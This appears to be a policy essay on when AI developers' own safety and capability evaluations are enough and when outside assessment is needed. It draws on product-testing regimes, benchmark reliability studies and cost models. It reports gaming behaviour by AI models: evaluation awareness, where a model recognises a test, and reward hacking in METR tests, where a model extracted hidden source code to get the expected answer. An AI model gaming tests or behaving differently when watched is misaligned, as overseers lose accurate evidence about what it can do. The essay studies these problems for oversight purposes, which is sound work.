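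Repeating the official test also fails if the product can recognise it. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the test and reduced pollution while it lasted, so the cars passed but polluted far more in normal driving. University researchers noticed the difference when they measured exhaust on the road. In 2015 the EPA told carmakers that it would add tests under conditions they couldn't predict. Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem for AI, which is harder to deal with because a model may recognise a test even if nobody designed it to.

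### Toy companies with their own laboratories

U.S. law normally requires an outside laboratory to test children's products. However, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can accept a "firewalled" laboratory, one that a manufacturer owns, manages or controls, if it finds that the laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The commissioners decide each application by formal order.

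A firewalled laboratory needs the same technical accreditation as an independent one. It must also have procedures that protect its results from undue influence by the manufacturer or anyone else. If someone tries to hide or influence a result, the laboratory must tell the CPSC immediately, and employees must be able to report such attempts to the agency confidentially. Boeing's authorised representatives often had no duty to report such attempts to the FAA.

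In 2009 the CPSC approved several laboratories belonging to Mattel, which had recalled large numbers of toys over lead paint two years earlier. The choice was uncomfortable, although Mattel was large enough to afford good equipment and had a strong reason to avoid another scandal. The legal test also requires a prediction, because nobody can know in advance how many dangerous toys a new laboratory will miss. Still, the law rightly compares the maker's laboratory with the independent one that would otherwise do the work, and puts the burden of proof on the maker.

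### Does AI evaluation meet the same conditions?

All four regimes limit the maker's control over the test, to different degrees. NIST writes the inputs and marks the answers, the EPA prescribes the driving pattern, and a firewalled laboratory tests toys against federal safety rules. GLP gives companies the most freedom to design their own studies, and critics find its results easiest to attack. AI evaluations mostly lack such limits. Even in the RNA test that Dyno supplied, Anthropic set the thresholds. A government server could run some AI tests much as NIST does, by sending the developer unseen questions and marking the answers. This would work for questions with known answers, but it would not settle whether a model is safe to release, which is a judgement more like assessing a module's security than checking a hash function.

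Three of the regimes also require some separation between the people who check the product and those who develop it or run the study. The EPA has no such general rule for carmakers, but the settlement with Hyundai and Kia required a version of it. AI developers could meet this condition without any scientific advance by barring evaluators from work on the model they test and letting them report confidentially to a regulator. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which covers part of this. But none of the main AI laws accredits a developer's own test team or requires it to be independent of the staff who build the model.

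AI test teams also don't have to prove their competence to a regulator. NIST's *Cryptographic and Security Testing LAP* requires a laboratory to examine a practice product before it can test modules. Moore and colleagues explain that these products contain deliberate faults, which the laboratory has to find. A regulator could similarly test a developer's team's skill at elicitation by giving it a model with a deliberately hidden dangerous ability and seeing whether the team finds it.

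AI developers are much closer to meeting the condition on records. Logging every input and output of an automated evaluation costs far less than having a technician weigh rats for two years. But AI laws mostly require frameworks, reports and technical documentation, which can leave out individual runs. Outsiders may therefore have no right to see a developer's abandoned runs, the kind of evidence that mattered at Hyundai and Kia.

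The penalties for a false result vary widely. Hyundai and Kia gave up more than $300 million over errors of a few miles per gallon, and a dishonest laboratory manager can go to prison. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which would matter little to a leading developer. The EU can impose a much more serious penalty on the provider of a general-purpose model, a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

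A large fine won't deter a company that expects nobody to find out, so the authority's ability to check for itself may matter most. The EPA can call in a prototype or borrow a car from its owner, and the CPSC can buy a toy in a shop. Anyone can buy access to a released AI model too, but only with its safeguards on. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, mainly when the company's information is insufficient or there is a serious risk to investigate. The Commission can therefore investigate suspicions, but it can't routinely repeat a share of every company's tests. In the United States, no federal law lets an agency require a developer to hand over a model for testing before release. To copy the EPA, an agency would need access to the version without safeguards and the right to choose its own prompts, tools and budget.

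## How reliable are AI developers' own evaluations today?

AI developers test their models without most of the constraints that regulators place on carmakers and cryptography laboratories, so we might expect their results to be less reliable. There is little direct evidence either way. In an ideal study, a developer and an outsider would test the same models for the same purpose, and researchers would later count how often each had been wrong. The published comparisons fall well short of this. They show that ordinary choices about a test can change the score substantially and that developers rarely report those choices, but outsiders' results have many of the same problems.

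### Do outsiders get the same scores?

The largest comparison uses Evaluation Cards (Reuel et al., June 2026), a tool that collects published test results. It held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, the results came from only one party, so most scores could not be checked against another party's.

Evaluation results often come from third parties. Of the 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, 186 did. But outside results tend to arrive late. According to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), developers report most of the scores for leading models, and independent checks follow weeks or months after release. At launch, the public may therefore have little evidence beyond the company's own tests.

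Where several parties did report, Reuel and colleagues counted their scores as divergent if they differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 points on a test marked out of 100. Scores diverged in 7.2% of the about 900 pairings that more than one party reported, and in 51.9% (94) of the 181 cases where different organisations had scored the same model on the same metric. The first rate is probably so much lower because it includes many pairings with no comparable scores, as the parties used different metrics or different parts of a benchmark. So 51.9% is the better estimate of how often comparable scores disagree, although the 181 cases are a small, non-random sample.

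Some of this disagreement is due to chance, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for. If a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right, two honest runs of the test would differ by more than 5 percentage points over 40% of the time. With 1,000 questions, that would happen only about 2% of the time. A 6-point gap that could easily be chance on a short test may therefore need another explanation on a long one.

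The 51.9% also doesn't measure how often developers' claims fail to hold up, because both parties may be outsiders. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Meta's Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, while another outside group, Arcadia Impact, reported 61.8%. That gap is too large to be due to chance. The two groups may have tested different sizes of Llama 3.2 or asked the questions differently. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics test, three organisations' scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. If outsiders can disagree this much with each other, a gap between a developer's score and an outsider's is weak evidence that the developer was biased.

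### What developers leave out

To find out why two scores differ, we need to know how each party ran the test. Reuel and colleagues took 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported, and checked the entries for the most basic settings, such as the maximum number of tokens and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of this information on average, and developers' entries contained 0.0%.

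The way the database collects results may explain part of the gap. Many entries come directly from testing software that can log the settings automatically, and the database could easily miss a setting that a developer mentioned in a footnote. Outsiders' 16.6% is also poor. But anyone who wanted to repeat one of these 180 tests would usually have had to guess how the developer ran it.

Developers often compare their models with rivals that they haven't tested themselves. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 22 of them, the developer had copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Only eight developers reran the competing models under the same conditions as their own, and only eight reports included any evaluation by a third party. When scores are copied, readers can't tell whether the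 new model is better or had an easier test. Copying a score isn't dishonest, and sometimes a developer has no way to run the other model.

Outside evaluators don't always describe their methods fully either. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) compared developers' system cards, third-party evaluation reports and papers introducing new benchmarks. Only 13% of these documents stated how much effort or computing power the testers had spent on elicitation. System cards disclosed the least, and third-party reports disclosed less than benchmark papers on most points.

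Developers also decide which subjects to report on. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that came out later, 211 of them entirely by third parties. The study covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. It scored the level of detail from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough information to understand and interpret the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations.

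This comparison is somewhat unfair to developers. The researchers scored each developer's report on all seven subjects, but they found outside papers by searching for those same subjects, so a paper on bias was almost certain to say a lot about bias. Also, the scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the test was.

Declines in reporting over time are harder to excuse, because developers evidently knew how to produce results they had published before. Their reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta published detailed results on bias for its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. One employee of a for-profit developer told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The researchers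 interviewed only ten people, so we can't say how common this attitude is.

On some subjects, outsiders can't supply the information that developers leave out. Only 8% of developers' reports discussed the labour behind data and content moderation, and third parties published almost nothing on it either. An outsider can ask a model thousands of questions without learning who labelled its training data or what they earned.

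### How the harness and budget change a score

OpenAI argued in its May 2026 guidance that a test's harness should depend on what the tester wants to show. To compare two models fairly, a tester can give both the same standard harness. To find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, the tester should use the strongest tools and largest budget that a capable attacker would plausibly have. A simple standard harness may rank models correctly while making all of them look less dangerous than they are.

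GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into, when the software running it used compaction. Compaction replaces the earlier parts of a session with a summary when the session becomes too long for the model to handle at once. Without it, the model can lose track of what it has already done. A tester who left out compaction would record a failure of the software as a weakness of the model.

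The token budget can matter just as much. OpenAI cites a cyber evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even the score at 100 million tokens was a lower bound on what the model could do.

The effect varies greatly from one test to another. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than testers usually allow:

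| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
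| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

These averages are rough, especially for FrontierMath, where the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. But they rule out a simple correction, such as adding ten points to every low-budget score, because more than 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference on HealthBench. A tester has to try larger budgets to learn whether they change the score.

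McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit more than one answer, and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. Compared with counting only the first answer, this raised scores by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model received feedback from the software on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't.

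The right score depends on who would use the model. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, so the best of many attempts may be a fair measure of the danger. A patient asking for medical advice can't tell which of five answers is best. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so counting the best answer would make a model seem more useful to patients than it is.

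OpenAI recommends that testers consider the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. Suppose a model completes an attack in one of every 50 attempts, and each attempt costs a dollar. An attacker who can safely keep trying would pay about $50 for a successful attack, even though a 2% success rate might make the model look weak.

Token budgets also affect estimates of how quickly AI is improving. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated time horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, at 80% reliability. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget is most likely to run out on the hardest tasks. Models solved about 8% of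 AISI's cyber tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens.

All of these choices can be legitimate, so a developer could pick whichever suits it without breaking any rule. A company has a reason to use a large token budget when it advertises a model's coding skill and a small one when it tests the same model for hacking. None of these studies shows that developers do this deliberately. AISI itself used the limit of 2.5 million tokens in some of its tests so that it could compare models, and acknowledged that the limit and its simple harness made models look less capable than they were. A low token budget in a developer's report is therefore a reason to doubt a low score, but it doesn't prove bad faith.

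### Cheating models, leaked answers and broken tasks

Models sometimes get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. When METR tested GPT-5.4, automated scoring alone implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had solved some tasks through shortcuts. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, OpenAI reports.

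The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon at 50% reliability |
|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours) |
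| Left those attempts out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Counted it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, relying partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared from its own tests.

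Reward hacking usually makes a model look more capable than it is, which is the safer mistake in a test for dangerous capabilities. But a developer that simply marks every suspicious success as a failure could make the opposite mistake and miss evidence of a different danger. For example, a model that breaks into a hidden file to find the answer hasn't shown that it can write the program the task asked for, but it may have shown that it can hack.

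Careful review takes much longer than running the test. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a typical evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which should take about a day but in practice takes at least one or two weeks. Staff restart failed runs, fix tasks and check whether the model had enough tokens. Software and people flag possible reward hacks, and several reviewers then decide how to score them. A developer that wants a result by the next morning would have to skip much of this work.

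Contamination can also inflate a score. This happens when a benchmark's tasks or answers appear in a model's training data, or when a model with internet access looks them up during the test. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether a model can recite details of a task before solving it. Few testers report on the problem. Only 5% of the documents in *Benchmark Contamination* addressed direct contamination. A developer can search the training data for leaked answers more easily than an outsider can, but an outsider is better placed to write questions the developer has never seen.

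Some benchmark tasks are broken. A capable model can fail because the answer key is wrong, a file is missing, or the scoring requires a detail that isn't in the instructions. A task can also be too easy, for instance if someone left the answer in a hidden file. A third party that uses the same benchmark will run into the same broken tasks.

### Mistakes by automatic graders

Even a mathematics test can be hard for software to mark, because a model may write "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2", or put the right answer in an unexpected format. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested answer-checking software on pairs of answers certified as equivalent. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. For answers in scientific notation, some checkers accepted none and others accepted all.

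These pairs don't represent an ordinary test, so they don't show that half of all published mathematics scores are wrong. The software worked as intended, but its designers had made different decisions about which formats to accept. Testers almost never report which configuration they used. If a developer and an outsider use different settings, they could get different scores from the same answers.

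Language models that grade open-ended answers can make mistakes too. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes how the institute gave its model graders marking guides written by experts and calibrated their marks against human ones. The institute still warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, partly because the grading could contain errors and the tests didn't resemble real use.

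An outside tester may also depend on a developer's model for grading. For Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to grade answers from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. GPT-4o-mini might have scored answers written in a style like its own higher, though their results don't show that it did.

This kind of risk is greater when a developer uses its own models to write or grade its tests. If the grader and the model it is grading learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes, and the grader could mark a confident wrong answer as correct. A model that writes the test questions could leave out the subjects it handles worst. The developer might also have trained the new model on feedback from the same grader, which would teach it to write answers that the grader scores highly. Having people check a sample of the marks, as NAAIMES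 advises, would catch some of these problems. So would using a second grader from another company, although models from different companies can make the same mistakes too.

### Which problems would an outsider fix?

Outside evaluators also have small budgets, faulty graders and broken tasks, so handing them a test would do little to solve these problems. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its published time horizons. Two months later, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. AISI noted that its estimates of longer horizons relied on only six tasks that take people eight hours or more. A developer with more money and staff might have been able to build more long tasks.

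Developers can also help outsiders run better tests. OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models at least once with Codex, its own coding agent, so that a cruder harness doesn't lead them to underestimate a model. This is a sensible minimum, but an evaluator that stopped there would miss any capabilities that Codex fails to elicit.

Outside evaluators are most useful where a developer would rather not investigate or publish its findings. An independent body that chose what to test could have kept testing for bias after companies lost interest. It would also have less reason to stop trying to elicit a model's full capabilities once a score looked safely low. Outsiders can also find weaknesses in a company's internal operations. In October 2026, a METR review found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

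These benefits depend on whether the outside evaluator is free to report what it finds. Because OpenAI had shared confidential information for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, its communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR said the two organizations had an informal understanding that the review was only for confidential material, and that METR didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

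## What should decide whether a developer's own test is enough?

An outside assessment takes time and money, and the outsider may do no better than the developer. Regulators of many kinds of product have had to decide whether to require one. NIST's *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) advises American agencies to find their "confidence point" by weighing the risk that products will break the rules, and the consequences if they do, against the cost and time of showing that they comply. It provides ten questions to help with this, including whether the perceived risk is high, whether scientific methods can settle the matter, how well the industry has complied before, whether penalties deter cheating, and how likely a recall is.

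The testing industry had some influence on these questions. UL, a testing company, urged NIST to adopt a very similar list from an international federation of inspection agencies. Testing companies earn more when regulators want independent checks, but the list isn't obviously slanted in their favour, since it includes an industry's record, and a good record counts towards letting makers test their own products.

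A companion guide, *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), explains that a maker's own declaration is generally used when failures would have mild consequences, when penalties are suitable, or when bad products can be effectively removed from the market. One of these conditions can make up for the lack of another. For example, American carmakers certify dangerous products themselves, but they face recalls and fines.

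### Six criteria

NIST's questions and the record of product regulation suggest six criteria for AI.

The most important factor is how much harm a model could do if it wrongly passed the test, and whether anyone could undo that harm. Whoever judges this should consider the worst plausible outcome rather than the average one, and count harm to people who never chose to use the product. A company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the company's own servers, but not once thousands of people have downloaded it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, adds that a closed model's parameters might leak, and suggests that evaluators should in some cases test such a model as if the company were going to publish it.

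Relying on a developer's own test is also safer when failures show soon after release. That depends on who would notice a failure, whether they could trace it to the model, and how long that would take. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, its developer will probably hear about it the same day. A hiring tool that slightly marks down older applicants might do so for years without anyone noticing, because each applicant sees only their own rejection.

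The third criterion is whether an agreed, valid test exists. Agreement limits the developer's freedom to choose a convenient test, but people can agree on a test that measures the wrong thing. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* gives the example of a standard for a coffee pot's cord, which can't show that the whole pot is electrically safe because it doesn't cover the heating element. The Frontier Model Forum raises the same problem for AI. A test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon, and a hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles. A test meets this criterion if independent experts accept its result as evidence about the harm itself and two competent teams would get much the same result.

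A developer is less likely to report a false result if someone may check it, so it matters whether outsiders can repeat the test cheaply. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a repeat may require a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which are often difficult to obtain. Repeating the test can also take a lot of time and computing power, and the scores will vary because models are partly random. Anyone applying this criterion should estimate the cost of one repeat and find out whether an outsider has the right to run it, since even a cheap repeat is no safeguard if the developer can refuse to allow it.

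A fifth criterion is how much the developer would gain from a false pass. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) examines when society should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it should set safety rules beforehand. Two of its four factors directly affect a company's incentives: whether it could pay for all the harm it caused, and whether anyone would sue it. A developer will lose customers if its model corrupts their data, but it may lose nothing if the model helps a criminal attack a stranger and nobody learns which model was used. So it makes sense to compare what a delayed launch would cost the company with the share of the harm it would pay for.

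Finally, the assessor needs the right expertise and information. Developers know their own models best, but governments hold classified information about weapons. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outside assessment may be particularly helpful in that area. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating the need for secrecy, because much of the work on biological risks doesn't require a security clearance.

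Regulators also sometimes treat companies' trade secrets as a reason to accept their word. In 2022 NIST told agencies buying software to accept makers' own attestations unless a risk-based approach called for a second or third party. This was partly to address concerns about cost and intellectual property, according to Washington Technology's *NIST Suggests Agencies Accept the Word of Software Producers Per Executive Order* (2022). The executive order behind the advice was a response to SolarWinds, a campaign in which hackers reached federal agencies through a software supplier. Trade secrets are a fairly weak reason to exclude outsiders altogether, since, as Brundage and colleagues point out, companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms.

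By these criteria, a developer's own test is enough if a wrong pass would do limited harm that people would notice quickly and the developer could reverse. It can also be enough for a more serious harm if the test is valid and agreed on, and outsiders can repeat it and sometimes do. The occasional repeats are essential because some American defence contractors made false declarations even with an agreed standard. In all other cases, an outsider should take part, and the more the developer would gain from a false pass, the more of the work the outsider should control. Expertise matters mostly for choosing that outsider.

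### What an outside assessment is worth

A simple model makes the trade-off easier to see. An outside assessment pays for itself when

p(a − b)L > C

- p is the chance that the system is unsafe.
- a is the chance that an unsafe system gets released if only the developer tests it.
- b is the same chance if an outsider assesses it too.
- L is the harm that an unsafe release would do.
- C is the cost of the outside assessment, including delay.

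Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 5% chance of being unsafe, that the developer's own test would miss the problem 40% of the time, and that adding an independent assessment would cut this to 20%. The assessment would then prevent an unsafe release in 0.05 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 1% of cases. If it costs $2 million, it is worth paying for when an unsafe release would do more than $200 million of harm.

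The result depends heavily on the numbers:

| Change to the example | Chance that the outsider prevents an unsafe release | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $200 million |
| The system is much more likely to be unsafe (p = 0.2) | 4% | $50 million |
| The system is very unlikely to be unsafe (p = 0.001) | 0.02% | $10 billion |
| The developer tests better (a = 0.25) | 0.25% | $800 million |
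| The outsider adds less (b = 0.35) | 0.25% | $800 million |

Better testing by the developer and worse testing by an outside assessor have the same effect on the break-even point, but only better testing makes the public safer. A developer that wants to avoid outside assessment therefore has to show that its own miss rate is low, not just that outsiders make mistakes.

How much an outsider lowers b depends on the method. The Frontier Model Forum separates "confirmation", which checks the developer's own tests and reasoning, from "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders choose their own methods. If the main worry is that the developer didn't try hard enough, the outsider's own methods should lower b more than a rerun of the developer's test. A finding that the developer ignores doesn't lower b, because the unsafe system still gets released.

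C should include the cost of false alarms. Suppose the outsider also wrongly holds back 2% of safe systems, and each delay costs $50 million. That adds almost $1 million to the average cost of an assessment and raises the break-even harm from $200 million to nearly $300 million. *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, a guide to American practice, warns that excessive requirements may raise costs and delay products.

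Fast detection after release lowers L. If a fault does $10 million of harm a day, a company that finds and fixes it in five days limits the harm to $50 million, and the outside assessment in the original example isn't worth its cost. If the company takes 60 days, the harm reaches $600 million and the assessment is easily worth it. The assessment breaks even if the fix takes 20 days. Monitoring and incident reports can therefore partly replace testing before release, but only if the harm builds up gradually instead of falling mostly on the first day.

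A developer shouldn't be the only one to apply this formula, because it pays most of the assessment's cost (C) but may pay for only a small part of the harm from an unsafe release (L). Suppose an unsafe release would do $1 billion of harm, and a $2 million assessment would prevent $10 million of expected harm. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, the assessment saves it $1 million, which is less than the assessment costs, so it would be rational to refuse.

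Shavell modeled this problem mathematically in a second paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984). Liability alone gives companies too little reason to be careful, because they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Regulation alone also fails to reduce risk by the right amount, because the regulator doesn't know enough about the risk. Using both is generally better. For AI, this is an argument for combining outside assessment with penalties rather than treating either as a full substitute for the other.

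### When nobody knows the numbers

Carnahan and Phelps treat the confidence point as an estimate with no formula behind it, and the need for caution is even greater with AI. An agency that regulates toasters can check records of past fires. For a new AI capability, there may be no past failures to count, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether p is 0.001 or 0.2. In the example, the break-even harm is $10 billion at the lower value and $50 million at the higher one.

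The harm is even harder to estimate if the worst case is a catastrophe. A large enough L can justify any assessment, however small p is, so people who disagree about AI can each choose a number that supports what they already believe. The formula also uses averages, so it gives the same $100 million for a 1-in-10 chance of $1 billion of harm and a 1-in-10,000 chance of $1 trillion. It is reasonable to worry more about the second, since no company could pay for it and society might not recover.

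Trying a range of values is better than arguing about one. If outside assessment is worth doing across the whole plausible range, the exact numbers don't matter. If the answer changes within the range, the uncertainty is a reason to involve outsiders, at least for a time, because their work helps reveal how often developers miss problems. A regulator could also estimate a and b by testing both teams on models with hidden abilities. If the developer's team finds nearly all of them, the developer has a good argument for doing more of the testing itself.

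### How much should outsiders do?

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine whole companies, not only the models they release. They argue that internal evaluation tends to fall short because developers can't fully anticipate the external risks of their systems and have an incentive to release them. A company can also cause harm with a model it uses only internally, or by letting someone steal one. The public would probably be slow to notice either problem, so the case for whole-company audits is strong on both speed of detection and incentives.

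Their proposal is weaker where no agreed test exists. They accept that audits need meaningful standards to measure companies against, and that costs rise with the level of assurance. Partly for this reason, they propose four levels of assurance. The lowest is a baseline for the most capable AI generally, and the next is a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditing a company yearly could also spread the cost over many models. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they may benefit if demand for audits grows.

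The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, sees a narrower role for outside assessments, arguing that they can complement internal safety work but not replace it. It considers them particularly valuable when a model approaches or reaches a dangerous-capability threshold, and says targeted confirmation may be enough for models far below one. This fits the criterion of harm and avoids using scarce expertise on minor releases. But developers usually rely on their own tests to judge how close a model is to a threshold. A developer that doesn't try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities may wrongly conclude that it needs less outside help. The forum's factors for choosing the right mix of assessments include deployment context and internal expertise, but not how much the developer would gain from a false pass.

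In March 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, published the results of a consultation on AI accountability. Its *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) lists the US Chamber of Commerce and OpenAI among those who favoured voluntary commitments. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wanted policymakers to encourage self-assessment by companies' internal teams. The AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, called instead for mandatory audits.

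Three civil-society groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, rejected self-regulation and distrusted any system that relied mainly on auditing, especially by the company itself or a contractor it hired. They believed such systems tend to strengthen the largest companies, overburden small ones and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law.

The business groups had a good point about expertise. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) agreed that internal evaluation was then more mature than independent evaluation. BSA, a software trade group, added that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish what they found. This is a serious argument against publishing every internal assessment, but a confidential outside review would largely address the concern. The critics had the better argument about incentives, although a mandatory audit without a valid test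 may reassure people more than it protects them. NTIA recommended both internal and independent evaluation and thought self-assessment was "unlikely to be sufficient".

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examine which outsider should do which part of the work. They compared nine auditing systems, most of them American, for high-risk industries. Government bodies were more involved where third parties could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive, and checking a company's claims was expensive. They concluded that auditors chosen by the company are suitable only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. This condition is close to the EU's rule for makers of password managers.

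Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private evaluators under public oversight could handle tests that only involve querying the model, as well as audits of governance and security. Large jurisdictions might need hundreds of government staff for this. Brundage and colleagues would leave more to private auditors, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, and partly to avoid giving one institution too much power over AI.

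A high checking cost can count against outside assessment and still be a reason for government to get involved. In the cost model, an expensive check raises C, which weakens the case for outside assessment. But when a check is expensive, few outsiders will repeat the developer's test, so a false result is more likely to go unnoticed. Government can pay for a check that no customer or charity could afford, and in the case studies by Stein and colleagues, high checking costs went with more government involvement.

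The case studies show who does the auditing but don't measure how well it works. Stein and colleagues describe public bodies as heavily involved at every stage of aviation audits, but the FAA had delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification tasks to Boeing. A government's formal role may be a poor guide to how much it checks.

Thurnherr and colleagues apply similar reasoning to who should write the tests. They would first ask which organisations are capable, given their skills, money, access to the model and security clearances. Among those, they would look for one that can work quickly and is independent enough for the seriousness of the risk. A company with a conflict of interest might still be suitable if others can verify its work. For each test, they would ask whether a public body could tell if the test didn't work, and how long that would take. If it would take several years, the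 company's greater expertise is a poor reason to let it write the test.

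## Which AI risks can be left to developer-run automated tests?

A chatbot that gets an opening time wrong needs very different testing from one that could help someone make a weapon. Risks fall into three groups based on the criteria of harm, speed of detection, whether a valid test exists, whether it is cheap to repeat, incentives, and expertise. For some risks, the developer's own testing is enough. For others, the developer can run the tests, but outsiders should repeat or inspect some of them. For the rest, outsiders should do part of the testing with their own methods before anyone relies on the result.

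| Risk | Is the developer's testing enough? | Evidence that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors, regressions, unwanted refusals, simple content-policy failures | Yes | Outside tests that keep finding serious errors the developer missed or ignored |
| Wrong voting information | With outside checks | Several elections in which developers' published error rates matched outsiders' |
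| Privacy leaks | With outside checks | Developers' tests that miss personal records an outsider has planted |
| Discrimination in decisions about people | No | An agreed test of the system as customers use it, which outsiders can repeat |
| Harm to children or distressed users | No | Simulated conversations that reliably predict what clinicians find in real ones |
| Biological and chemical misuse | No | Automated scores that predict laboratory results over several generations of models |
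| Cyber capability | With outside checks | Well-funded outsiders who regularly get much higher scores than developers |
| Safeguards against cyber misuse | No | Automated attacks that find nearly everything skilled human attackers find |
| Misaligned behaviour | No | Developers' tests that reliably find faults outsiders have hidden in a model |
| AI research ability | No | Test scores that track measured speed-ups inside companies |
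| Models used inside the company | No | Years of outside inspections that find no serious incident the company had missed or withheld |

### Errors that anyone can look for

Lawmakers can leave most testing of a chatbot's accuracy to its developer, because users notice many mistakes within days and the company can usually correct them. Software can grade its answers to questions with known answers, and anyone with an account can repeat the test. A company whose product is often wrong also loses customers.

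Developer-run tests can also cover regressions, where a new version of a model fails at something the old version did well. The developer puts the same questions to both versions and compares the answers. Outsiders can do this only while the old version is available to them, and Charnock and colleagues consider such lasting access important for repeating tests. Unwanted refusals, such as a model declining to explain how a vaccine works, annoy customers, who complain or leave. Simple content-policy failures, such as swearing in an app for schools, are easy for software to count.

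Outsiders can learn a lot about a public AI product, as a test before the November 2026 US midterm elections shows. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a research firm to question seven AI products about voting and candidates. The firm took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In an October sample of questions about how to vote, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four, and ChatGPT one time in ten.

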